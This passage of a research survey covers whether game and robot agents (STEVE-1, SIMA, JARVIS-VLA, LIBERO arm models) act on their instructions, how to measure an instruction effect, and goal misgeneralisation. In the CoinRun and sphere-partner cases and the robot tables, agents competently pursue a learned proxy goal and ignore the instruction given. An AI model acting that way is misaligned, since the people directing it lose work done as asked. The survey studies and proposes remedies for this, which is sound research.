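Even then, STEVE-1 often ignored its goal and played like VPT. The solution was classifier-free guidance, which SIMA 1 later used too. With a well-chosen guidance strength, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as without guidance.

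Most of STEVE-1's capability came from VPT. A copy trained from scratch on the same data could dig up dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees. The training added to VPT, about 1 per cent of the total computation, mainly taught STEVE-1 to use existing skills when instructed.

### What STEVE-1 did when told

The table shows how much more STEVE-1 achieved with a relevant text instruction than VPT did. STEVE-1 had two and a half minutes per attempt, and the captioned version of VPT had five.

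| | Compared with VPT given no instruction | Compared with VPT given text |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 75 times | 3.3 times |
| Wood collected | 4.9 times | 4.4 times |
| Seeds collected | 22 times | 8.1 times |
| Distance travelled | 4.3 times | 2.2 times |

When STEVE-1's instruction concerned something other than a given item, it gathered less of that item than VPT did with no instruction. This suggests that these ratios don't come from STEVE-1 simply gathering more of everything. It is good evidence of an instruction effect, meaning that an agent achieves a goal more often when told to than when told nothing or something else. The sample was small, with ten attempts per instruction.

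Clips often worked better than words, perhaps because a clip is more precise and converting text loses some meaning. Lifshitz and colleagues tested clips for 11 simple tasks, such as looking at the sky or opening the inventory, and watched the resulting videos. For eight of the tasks, the matching clip worked better than any of the others. For the other three, the agent mixed up breaking leaves with breaking wood, swimming with exploring, and going underwater with swimming.

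STEVE-1 could also follow a clip too literally. If the clip showed a player hitting a block but ended before the block broke, the agent avoided breaking blocks. The researchers fixed this for text instructions by choosing slightly later frames for the training data.

Wording made a large difference:

| Instruction | Average dirt collected |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 |
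| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 |
| "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" | 26.7 |

The last two instructions mean nearly the same thing to a person, but the longer one produced almost three times as much dirt. The network was the same in both cases, so the agent could collect far more dirt than it did when told to "get dirt". The exact words in the training labels mattered less. When Lifshitz and colleagues removed every label containing "dirt" or "dig" and retrained the text converter, the agent could still follow instructions to dig holes and get dirt, probably because MineCLIP had learnt the words from YouTube.

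The agent sometimes pursued a goal close to the one requested. When shown a clip of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that. This is helpful if no cows are around, but it is goal misgeneralisation if one is. Such mistakes became rarer with more training data. An agent trained on less data often looked up and punched the air when asked to look up and punch a tree.

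### Giving instructions in sequence

With an empty inventory, STEVE-1 almost always failed when told to build a tower or make wooden planks. Lifshitz and colleagues then tried *prompt chaining*, in which a person breaks the task into steps and gives an instruction for each in turn. For the first 1,500 frames of the tower task, they prompted the agent with a clip of gathering dirt, and for the next 1,500 with a clip of tower-building. It built a tower in 50 per cent of attempts, and a similar chain produced planks in 70 per cent.

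The agent collected dirt until the instruction changed, then used it to build a tower. So it had the skills for both halves of the task, but when told only to build a tower, it did not collect dirt first. One likely reason is that its training goals were never more than 200 frames, or ten seconds, ahead. Allowing more distant goals made the agent worse, because a player's actions at one moment have less to do with what happens much later.

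With chaining, a person chooses the subgoals, but small failure rates still accumulate. If failures were independent, an agent that carried out each instruction 90 per cent of the time would complete a chain of ten about 35 per cent of the time. STEVE-1 still could not obtain a diamond, build a house or do complex crafting, such as making a boat.

### Demonstrations and marked objects

A clip of less than a second can show a finished tower but not how to build it. The agent in *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accepts a longer video of someone doing the task. It learns from recorded play with no text labels. One network, the encoder, watches a whole stretch of play and summarises it as a goal code g, and the policy must reproduce the player's actions from that code and what it has seen so far. In simplified form, training minimises

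− Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ, g) + β · KL( q(g | whole video) ‖ p(g | video so far) ),

where q is the encoder's estimate of the goal after seeing everything, p is an estimate from the frames up to the present, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning. The second grows with the amount of information in the code that the earlier frames do not reveal, so the encoder has a reason to add only what helps the policy to reproduce the player's actions.

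Cai and colleagues give the example of a player with an axe facing a tree. Some players chop it down and others walk past. The earlier frames already show the tree and the axe, so the code only has to record which action the player is taking. Such a compact code is more likely to work in a different landscape.

The test had 30 tasks, with demonstrations recorded in a different type of landscape. Ten players compared videos of the agents in pairs. Their ratings put GROOT 150 points above STEVE-1, equivalent to winning 70 per cent of comparisons, but well below experienced human players. GROOT did especially well when the order of steps mattered, as in "dig three down and fill one up" or stacking two snow blocks and a pumpkin to make a snow golem. It did worse at crafting than STEVE-1 given clips. Crafting is very common in recorded play, so a picture of the outcome may be enough to trigger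 the usual routine.

A person can also instruct the ROCKET agents by marking an object on the screen. Marking a sheep shows which of two sheep the person means, which a video of someone shearing a sheep can't do, but a person can only mark what is already in view. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) separates these difficulties into three groups of tests. The first requires the agent only to understand an instruction in words, and the second to find a particular visible object, such as "the sheep on the right". In the third, the target is often out of sight at the start and the agent has 600 steps, about 30 seconds, to find and reach it, so one wrong turn can use up the time.

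### JARVIS-VLA

A vision-language-action model can read instructions directly, whereas STEVE-1 has to convert them into the code for a clip. *JARVIS-VLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from Qwen2-VL, a general model of images and text, and teaches it about *Minecraft* before teaching it to play. The model first learns from 277,000 written entries about the game. It then practises describing screenshots, answering questions about them and locating objects, with 404,000 examples for the last skill alone. Finally, it learns to imitate recorded play that comes with written instructions. It uses 51 rarely needed entries in its vocabulary as codes for key presses and mouse movements.

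Li and colleagues tested it on tasks from *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that has since grown to 3,452 basic tasks. They used at least five tasks in each of four categories and attempted each task at least 30 times. The table gives average success rates.

| Agent | Mining | Killing | Crafting | Smelting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloning only (no instruction) | 33% | 44% | 41% | 5% |
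| VPT with reinforcement learning (no instruction) | 25% | 28% | 55% | 20% |
| STEVE-1 | 54% | 38% | 57% | 33% |
| GROOT | 67% | 52% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen2-VL, tuned on the test tasks | 79% | 84% | 60% | 7% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 88% | 95% | 77% | 70% |

JARVIS-VLA did best in every category, but the comparison favours it. Li and colleagues tuned it on over 100 recordings for each test task, while STEVE-1 and GROOT ran in the benchmark's default configuration. With the same tuning but no lessons about *Minecraft*, Qwen2-VL beat both older agents at everything except smelting. Adding the lessons raised its success at smelting from 7 to 70 per cent. Smelting and crafting require precise mouse work in a menu, and of the lessons, practice at locating objects in images improved the model's play most.

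The scores show that JARVIS-VLA can reliably carry out short tasks it was trained on. They are weaker evidence that it can follow new instructions, although Li and colleagues also ran it on about 1,000 different instructions.

### Dreamer 4

Cloning limits an agent to what people did in the recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe an agent, Dreamer 4, that goes further by practising inside a learned imitation of the game. It uses 2,541 hours of recorded play and never touches *Minecraft* itself until the test. Training has three stages:

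1. A world model learns to predict the next frames from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. A policy learns by behaviour cloning. It receives a code for one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. The network also learns to predict when a task has succeeded.
3. The policy practises the tasks inside the world model, with the predicted successes as its reward.

The policy receives the task code, but the world model, the part of the network that predicts frames, does not. If it did, it might learn that the code for mining diamonds makes diamonds appear, because in the recordings that code accompanies stretches of play in which someone finds one. In the third stage, training uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much, so that tasks with large returns do not outweigh the others.

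The imitation of Minecraft is fairly accurate. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier model that Hafner and colleagues tested, a person could complete only 5.

In the main test, Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour games, starting each with an empty inventory, while the researchers gave it task codes in a fixed sequence leading to a diamond. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. A vision-language-action model that the team trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent.

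Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in only about one in 40 of the games in which it made an iron pickaxe. People often need more than 10,000 further actions to find one, so the drop probably reflects the difficulty of the search more than a failure to adopt the goal. Because the codes arrived in roughly the order in which players normally make these items, the test does not show whether Dreamer 4 would make a wooden pickaxe on request when it had the materials for a stone one. VPT often would not. Dreamer 4 would also need more training to take on a task beyond its original 20, although Hafner and colleagues say that text could easily replace the codes.

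### Where instructions work and where they fail

Zheng and colleagues designed MCU partly because some of MineDojo's tasks were duplicates and others were impossible even for people, such as building a life-sized replica of "your house". MCU also sets the same goal at different levels of difficulty. In one version of a sheep hunt, the agent has a diamond sword and a sheep five blocks away. In a harder version, it has a wooden sword and the sheep is further away. Other variations add bad weather or misleading objects. GPT-4o assesses videos of the attempts, and its assessments agree with people's 91.5 per cent of the time.

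The leading agents had moderate success with the simpler versions of a task and did worse on the harder ones. The research group behind the benchmark also built GROOT and JARVIS-VLA, two of the agents it ranks, so the benchmark is not independent, but this result doesn't make those agents look good.

Easy scenes pose a different problem because an agent may do the right thing without being told. In Li and colleagues' results, VPT with reinforcement learning crafted the requested item 55 per cent of the time without receiving the request, while STEVE-1, which received it, succeeded 57 per cent of the time. The cloned VPT did better than STEVE-1 at killing, where an agent holding a sword and facing a sheep has little need of an instruction. STEVE-1 beat both versions of VPT by at least 21 percentage points at mining and 13 at smelting, so the instructions probably helped with those tasks.

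*CrafterDojo* (2025) makes a stricter comparison in Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional game modelled on *Minecraft*. An agent built like STEVE-1 and one that receives no instructions are each given the materials for an item and ten steps to make or place it. Because the agents already have the materials, they cannot fail by being unable to gather them, and ten steps leave little time to make the right item by habit after doing something else.

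Agents are most reliable when an instruction names a short action that players often perform and the scene already contains everything it requires. With task-specific training, success rates for such instructions can exceed 90 per cent. Agents are much less reliable when an instruction goes against what players usually do next or singles out one object among similar ones. The wording of an instruction can matter as much as what it asks for, at least for STEVE-1. Agents also do badly when an instruction names a result but leaves out the steps before it. *MineExplorer* (2026) tests this by linking several tasks so that each makes the next necessary and telling the agent only the final goal.

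## How can one tell that an agent is acting on its instruction?

A success rate alone does not show that an agent is acting on its instruction, because it includes the times the agent would have done the task anyway. STEVE-1 succeeded at crafting 57 per cent of the time when asked, but a version of VPT succeeded 55 per cent of the time without receiving the request.

### The instruction effect

The instruction effect subtracts those times. For a goal g it is

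P(reach g | told g) − P(reach g | told nothing, or told g′),

where g′ is some other goal. Both sets of runs should start from the same situations, so that only the instruction differs.

Here is an invented example with two agents in a strategy game. Each percentage is the share of runs in which the agent gathers wood.

| | Told to gather wood | Told to scout | Instruction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
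| Agent A | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Agent B | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

Agent A has the higher success rate, but the order to gather wood accounts for only 10 of its 60 points. Agent B is worse at gathering wood but much easier to direct.

Suppose an agent gathers wood in 60 per cent of runs when told to gather wood and in 50 per cent when told to scout. If it also gathers wood in 60 per cent of runs when given no instruction, the order to gather wood adds nothing, and the 10-point difference arises because scouting takes up time the agent would have spent on wood. Comparing against no instruction can also mislead, because a network that has never received an empty instruction may behave erratically when it gets one. It is therefore best to compare against both a different instruction and no instruction.

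Detecting a small effect also takes many runs. With n runs per instruction, the standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For agent A with 100 runs per instruction, the standard error is 7 points and the 95 per cent margin is about 14 points either way, so the effect could be due to chance. With 400 runs per instruction, the margin is about 7 points.

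An effect near zero may mean that the agent reaches g almost every time whatever the instruction, or that it cannot reach g at all. A change in behaviour is not enough to show that the agent followed its instruction. *Language2Drive* (2026), a study of simulated driving, points out that two routes can differ substantially while both violate their instructions. The experimenter therefore has to check that each run reached the goal its instruction named.

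### A control agent that never received instructions

Abi Raad and colleagues compared SIMA 1 with a control agent that had no language input in training or testing. Such an agent learns by imitation what people usually do in each situation, but not what they were asked to do. It scored 11 per cent on the selected *No Man's Sky* tasks and SIMA 1 scored 34, so uninstructed play was enough to reach about a third of SIMA 1's score, and the other 23 points depended on language in some way.

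The gap was wider across all seven test environments. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) reports scores as a percentage of the performance of agents that each trained on a single environment. SIMA 1 scored about 165 per cent and the control just above 30 per cent. Abi Raad and colleagues found that the difference was statistically reliable in every environment.

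Google DeepMind describes the control's behaviour as "appropriate but aimless". For instance, it might gather resources, which players do all the time, when the task was to walk somewhere. The control had some capability but did not direct it at the task.

The control is a different network, so the comparison does not quite isolate the effect of the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues note, in reviewing earlier research, that language can help an agent learn skills as well as choose between them, so some of the 23 points could come from SIMA 1 being more skilful. Giving one network several different instructions avoids this problem.

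Telling whether an agent is acting on its instruction also requires a scene in which several things are worth doing. Abi Raad and colleagues describe a task with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, where an agent could work out what to do without reading the instruction. They recommend testing several instructions from the same starting point. In their research environments, they also put distracting objects near the target and counted the attempt as a failure as soon as the agent interacted with one. In other tests, they gave the agent one goal and then interrupted it with another.

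### Changing the goal halfway

Stooke and colleagues ran a larger experiment on interruptions with their XLand agent, which had been trained with only one goal per episode. They took 500 tasks from the test set whose goals were a single statement, such as being near a particular object. Each episode lasted one and a half times as long as usual. For the first third, the agent had one goal, and its score did not count. They then replaced the goal and scored the agent on the new one for the remaining 900 steps. The other players stood still throughout.

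For comparison, the researchers ran the same agent on the same games but wiped its memory when the goal changed. It scored almost exactly the same with and without the wipe. Spending a minute on one goal did not stop the agent from taking up another, which would be surprising if it picked a routine at the start and stuck to it.

The experiment measures how much switching goals reduces performance, but it doesn't measure the instruction effect, because both versions of the agent received the new goal. Calculating that effect would also require knowing how often an agent that kept its old goal would have satisfied the new one by accident. The researchers plotted the score of an agent that acts at random, but that is a weaker comparison, since a competent agent pursuing another goal might still wander near the right object. The goals were also simple, and no opponent interfered.

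### Stopping when the task is done

An agent that gathers wood because it was told to fetch a log should stop when it has the log, while one that gathers wood out of habit will go on to the next tree. Both get the same score in most tests of game agents, because the test ends as soon as the agent appears to succeed.

One way Bolton and colleagues tightened their tests of SIMA 2 applies where software detects success from text on the screen. The text usually has to stay there for several seconds. An agent told to open the map might flick through every menu in the game and pass through the map on the way. A test that only required the map to appear would count this as a success, but the stricter test requires the agent to leave the map open. Bolton and colleagues say that this selects for more intentional behaviour, since an agent that considers the task complete will pause.

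For some tasks they also limited how many actions the agent may take after finishing. This limit is useful in practice too, because an agent that keeps pressing keys may spoil the starting point for the next instruction.

Stopping is useful evidence, but an agent can also learn to stop out of habit. SIMA 2 might have learnt, from training examples that end with the player standing still, to pause whenever a message appears about an item it has picked up. It would then pass many of the tests without comparing the message with its instruction. One could test this by telling it to gather wood and placing stone in its way. If it pauses after picking up the stone, it is reacting to the message.

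### Looking inside the network

The XLand agent cannot see its reward, so it has to recognise success by comparing the image with its goal. Stooke and colleagues looked for signs of this comparison in the network's internal activity.

The researchers collected activity from 30,000 test episodes and fitted a Kohonen network to it, producing a disc-shaped map that places similar patterns of activity close together. They fitted the map without labels for what was happening in the game. They then checked whether different parts of it corresponded to different facts, such as whether the agent was holding an object.

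They scored each fact by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of true and false cases that the map identified correctly. Ordinary accuracy can mislead because, if an agent satisfied its goal 90 per cent of the time, a map that always output "satisfied" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50 per cent. They counted a fact as present in the network if the map's balanced accuracy was at least 80 per cent.

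One feature that passed this test was whether the agent was currently satisfying its goal. The same scene can satisfy one goal and not another, so the network must have combined the image with the goal. The map reflected only whether the statements that mattered for the agent's current option were true, and not those that belonged to options it wasn't pursuing. This suggests that the goal affects which facts the network keeps track of, as one would expect if the agent were acting on it.

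A probe of this kind shows that the network contains information, but not that it uses the information to choose actions. The agent's changing estimates for the options in its goal are slightly better evidence of use, because it took the black pyramid to the yellow sphere only after the estimate for that option had jumped. A stronger test would be to change the estimate artificially and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

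An agent's behaviour can also suggest more certainty than its internal activity supports. When the agent stopped rearranging the three cubes, it seemed to have recognised success, but Stooke and colleagues report that its value estimate and internal activity still did not resemble those of an agent that had succeeded.

### Robot models that ignore their instructions

Simulated robot arms provide the clearest cases of capable agents whose behaviour depends little on their instructions. Many of the models that control these arms are vision-language-action models, as are the game agents SIMA 2 and JARVIS-VLA. The most common test is LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Leading models succeed at these tasks more than 90 per cent of the time.

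In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten versions of such models, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. One of the best, OpenVLA-OFT, normally succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. Its success fell to 60 per cent when they moved the camera and to 37 per cent when they changed the arm's starting position, but only to 82 per cent when they rewrote the instructions. This smaller drop is weak evidence that the model understood language, because its performance on one group of tasks hardly changed when they left the instruction blank. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the soup as before.

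In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a robot arm a string of random letters instead of the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket. The arm still picked up the salad dressing, with nearly the same movements as before. When they restored the instruction but put a can of soup in the dressing's place, the arm picked up the soup. When they left the place empty, it closed its gripper on nothing. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly, so a model can do well by memorising one sequence of movements for each scene.

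In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote new instructions for LIBERO's existing scenes. All the new tasks were possible, but the models had seen few or no examples of them in those scenes. The researchers recorded how often each model did the task it was given and how often it instead did the task it had learnt for that scene.

| Model | Did the new task | Did the old task |
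|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The models found the new tasks harder because they had practised them less, but this explains only part of the failure. When Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task required and kept the instructions the same, average success at one group of new tasks rose from 20 to 40 per cent. The models could therefore do more of these tasks than they did while the familiar object was on the table.

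These are cases of goal misgeneralisation, since the arm moves competently and completes a task, but not the one it was given.

### Scenes that give the task away

The same models can also follow instructions very reliably. LIBERO has four groups of tasks. In the Goal group, a single scene supports ten tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it. In the other three, the scene is usually enough to identify the task. Fang and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on all four groups, with and without instructions.

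| Task group | With instruction | Without instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.2 points |
| Long | 94.5% | 85.0% | 9.5 points |
| Spatial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 14.4 points |
| Goal | 97.9% | 10.0% | 87.9 points |

The four success rates with instructions are nearly identical, but success depends almost entirely on the instruction in Goal and hardly at all in Object. An agent that did the same one of ten tasks every time would score 10 per cent. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports roughly this behaviour in Goal scenes, where the model carried out one default task when given gibberish.

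Other studies found the same pattern. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic one such as "do something", and a modified π0 still succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time in Object but only 5.4 per cent in Goal. The exception is Fei and colleagues, who wrote that blank instructions clearly hurt OpenVLA-OFT only in Long. In the later measurements of the same kind of model, success collapsed in Goal instead, as one would expect.

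Xie and Alanwar then gave OpenVLA-OFT an instruction that belonged to a different task in the same scene. In the Goal group of tasks, it did the new task 97 per cent of the time. In the Object group, it did so at most 1 per cent of the time and almost always carried out the scene's usual task. The contrast remained when they repeated the test with a single network trained on all four groups, so the same network can follow its instructions in one kind of scene and ignore them in another.

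*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training produces this result. A clone gains from its instruction only what the words add to the images. That gain is at most H(g | o), the uncertainty about the instruction g when only the scene o is known. If ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, this limit is log 10, or about 2.3. If each scene comes with a single instruction, the limit is zero, and a network gains nothing in training from reading the words. In the paper's experiments on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, a model trained without any language succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model with instructions.

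A scene can give its task away in two ways, and an experimenter can measure the instruction's effect in only one of them. If the table holds only a knife, a board and a carrot, cutting the carrot may be the only sensible task. The agent will then do it without being told, and there is no reasonable alternative instruction g′ to try. In LIBERO's Object scenes, several objects are within reach and only the training data tie each scene to one of them, so an experimenter can ask for a different object. The standard benchmark does not do this, so its scores cannot distinguish a model that follows instructions from one that has memorised the scenes.

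A network may follow its instruction even when it could identify the task without it. Xie and Alanwar trained a model on the Goal tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task, so the model did not need the instruction. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the model still followed the instruction 92 per cent of the time, about as often as a model trained without squares. Its training had started from a network that could already use language, so it could fit the data using the instruction before it had learnt what the colours meant.

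Training methods matter too. In Object scenes, π0.5 ignored a changed instruction less completely than OpenVLA-OFT did. It carried out the new task in 28 per cent of episodes, the old one in 30 per cent, and neither in 42 per cent. Tests that only remove the instruction can overstate how much an agent relies on it. With gibberish, π0.5's success in Object fell to between 62 and 72 per cent, but some of this drop may have occurred because the input was unfamiliar, since π0.5 usually failed to follow the instruction when it named a different object.

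### Attempts to make models listen

Fang and colleagues adapted classifier-free guidance, which STEVE-1 and SIMA 1 also use, to robot movements. Their best version compares the instructed movement with an uninstructed one from a separate model trained without language. This raised π0.5's success at the new tasks from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent and reduced its completion of the old ones from 60.9 to 36.2 per cent, so guidance was better at stopping the old behaviour than at producing the new one. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4 to 2.1 per cent, as one would expect, because guidance amplifies a model's response to language and OpenVLA-OFT barely responds to it.

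A common way to prepare a model for guidance is to leave out the instruction at random during training, so that one network learns to act both with and without it. Training π0.5 this way reduced its success on one group of new tasks from 24.4 per cent to 3.7 per cent, even with guidance. Fang and colleagues conclude that the missing instructions further weakened the model's use of language.

*LangForce* changes the training objective instead. It trains the network both to copy the recorded actions and to form an internal summary for its actions that predicts the instruction better than the scene alone does. On four tasks in an unfamiliar simulator, the average success rate rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. A higher success rate is only indirect evidence that the model follows instructions better.

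*APT* (2026) scores whether a robot followed its instruction separately from whether it completed the task. Its method first trains a policy without language, then adds instructions in a second stage. On the set of tests with the largest gap, the resulting model followed its instruction 82 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for π0.5.

Changing the data may be the most direct remedy. On a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene and up to two of each alternative. They ran ten trials of each of four alternatives, such as taking the left-hand cup instead of the middle one.

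| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two examples per task were enough for a large improvement, although the main task had ten times as many. The sample is small, and the extra demonstrations also trained the arm on the new movements, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than from better use of the instruction.

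*Language2Drive* similarly recommends that training for driving should include several feasible behaviours from matching starting scenes, such as overtaking a car and following it, with the instruction determining which one is required. SIMA 2's reinforcement learning tasks already do something like this.

A model trained on episodes with different instructions may still not learn to respond when the instruction changes partway through an episode. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) examines robot models that fail to act on corrections. The researchers added a correction to the original instruction and measured the models' attention to each, meaning the weight a network gives to each part of its input. The correction received between 0.41 and 1.03 times as much attention as the original, so the models were not simply overlooking it. The researchers suspect the cause is the training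 data, in which the instruction stays the same while the arm approaches, grasps and moves an object. A model trained on such data can use the instruction once to identify the task and then follow the images. In the SIMA recordings, by contrast, a setter could change the instruction while the solver was still playing.

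## When an agent fails to do as told, does it lack the ability or the goal?

Suppose a player tells a *Minecraft* agent to shear a sheep and the agent fails to do it. The agent may have misread the order, much as STEVE-1 confused breaking leaves with breaking wood. It may be unable to carry out the order because it cannot keep the shears on a moving animal. Or it may be able to shear a sheep but have gone to chop down a tree instead, as players in its training recordings usually did.

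All three failures score zero. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something about the test and see what happens.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the order | Reword the order, or show a picture of the result | Success rises although the task is the same |
| It cannot carry the order out | Test each step of the task alone | It fails at a step even when that step is the whole task |
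| It competently pursues something else | Move or remove whatever it seems to be after | It follows the thing to its new place, or does the requested task once the thing is gone |

STEVE-1 collected nearly three times as much dirt when the request was reworded, so its low score with the shorter wording was partly due to misreading. The robot models that Fang and colleagues tested completed more of the requested tasks once the familiar object was removed from the table, which suggests a competing goal. An agent can also fail for several reasons at once, as those robots probably did, since they also had little practice at the new tasks.

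### Gemini models that could not play

The general-purpose Gemini models behind SIMA 2 are a good example of missing ability. Without gameplay training, Flash-Lite scored only 3.2 per cent and Pro only 7.0 per cent in Bolton and colleagues' tests.

Misreading the instructions is unlikely to explain scores this low, since SIMA 2 got its ability to follow instructions in French and Mandarin from Gemini. Gemini Pro could also work out what to do when another network handled the controls. In one demonstration, Gemini Pro read a diagram of how to build a campfire and passed the steps to SIMA 2, which built the campfire.

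A model that had the ability but not the goal might score just as badly, but different prompts would probably improve its score, and the team had already put considerable work into the prompts. Bolton and colleagues conclude that acting in a game is a separate capability, which models do not learn from pretraining on text and images. The form of control probably matters too. The Gemini 4 agents that beat *Minecraft* used a code library instead of a mouse, although they were also newer models.

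### The CoinRun experiment

In *CoinRun*, a simple platform game, the character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

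The test levels had the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. It had kept its ability but used it for something other than what its designers wanted, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

The reward function was correct. But when the coin is always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" call for the same actions and earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other. The agent had no goal input, but an instruction can be ambiguous in the same way. If the coin were on the right every time an agent was told "get the coin", the agent could learn that the words mean "go right".

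A success rate would have partly hidden the problem, because a character that runs right bumps into many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and added a baseline program that moves right, sometimes jumping, and ignores the coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves right | 55.5% |
| Trained agent | 59.1% |
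| Agent that pursues two guesses about the goal | 65.4% |
| Agent that pursues the guess a person chose | 71.7% |

The trained agent beat the baseline by only 3.6 percentage points, and even that margin may come from its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

The last two agents use a method called ACE. It compares training images with images from 50 test levels, for which it receives no rewards, and produces two guesses about what the original reward was for. A person can then look at one image for each guess and pick the right one. This single choice made the agent turn back for coins it had passed. But the method is proprietary, and the result is not zero-shot because the method uses images from the test levels.

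Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through and carried on in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The training method uses an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. The two had learnt different wrong goals from the same rewards. The actor had learnt to go right, but the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and was about the same whether or not a coin was visible.

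### Further cases of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained a second agent to open chests with keys, and Shah and colleagues collected several further examples.

| Task | Conditions in training | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collected every key before opening the last chests |
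| Collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection | Episodes of 25 steps, nearly always with monsters about | Episodes of 200 steps, with the monsters often destroyed early on | It went on collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Chop trees, which grow back faster when more are standing | The agent was still bad at chopping | It became good at it | It felled nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time |
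| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner showed the right order | The partner took a wrong order | The agent kept following the partner and losing reward |
| Work out sums after asking for unknown values | Ten examples, each with two unknowns | A sum with no unknowns | The language model Gopher asked "What's 6?" |

In the first two cases, the agents came to pursue a subgoal for its own sake. Keys are useful only for opening chests and shields only against monsters, but the agents kept collecting them even when they had enough, much as an agent with a scouting bonus might keep scouting.

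The sphere task shows the difference between losing an ability and having the wrong goal. It also shows that a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck and did nothing coherent, so it had lost the ability. With the misleading partner, it found its way around the obstacles as well as ever but had the wrong goal, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

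Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of these cases to go wrong, so the examples do not show how common the problem is.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to make the distinction mathematically precise. They calculated the probability that a path across a 20-by-20 grid came from an agent heading for a particular cell, with occasional random moves, rather than from a simple device that reacts only to the type of cell in front of it. The probability was 0.9999 for a path that went efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The researchers wrote the rules behind these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, where nobody can list all the possible goals.

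### Predicting and preventing it

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal, or proxy, when the proxy is correlated with the reward in training and is easier to learn. A proxy may be easier because it depends on a simpler feature or because the agent achieves it more often. These conditions help identify possible proxies, but not which one a network will learn. In one maze experiment, an agent that had learnt to reach a yellow diagonal line was tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The test showed that the agent favoured colour over shape, as it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

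The simplest remedy is to train agents in situations that separate the proxy from the goal. In *CoinRun*, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the monster game, training on episodes of 100 steps removed the problem, because the agent then met situations without monsters. Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle when they added demonstrations for a robot arm. But designers have to think of the right variation in advance, and mild variation may not be enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, they gradually widened the area where the cheese could be. The agent kept relying on the corner until the area was quite large.

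*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses minimax regret training, which makes a policy's largest regret on any level as small as possible. The regret on a level is the best possible score minus the policy's score. Ordinary training instead maximises the average score across levels.

Suppose the coin is on the right in 99 per cent of levels and on the left in the rest, and a level is worth 1.

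| Policy | Score, coin on the right | Score, coin on the left | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

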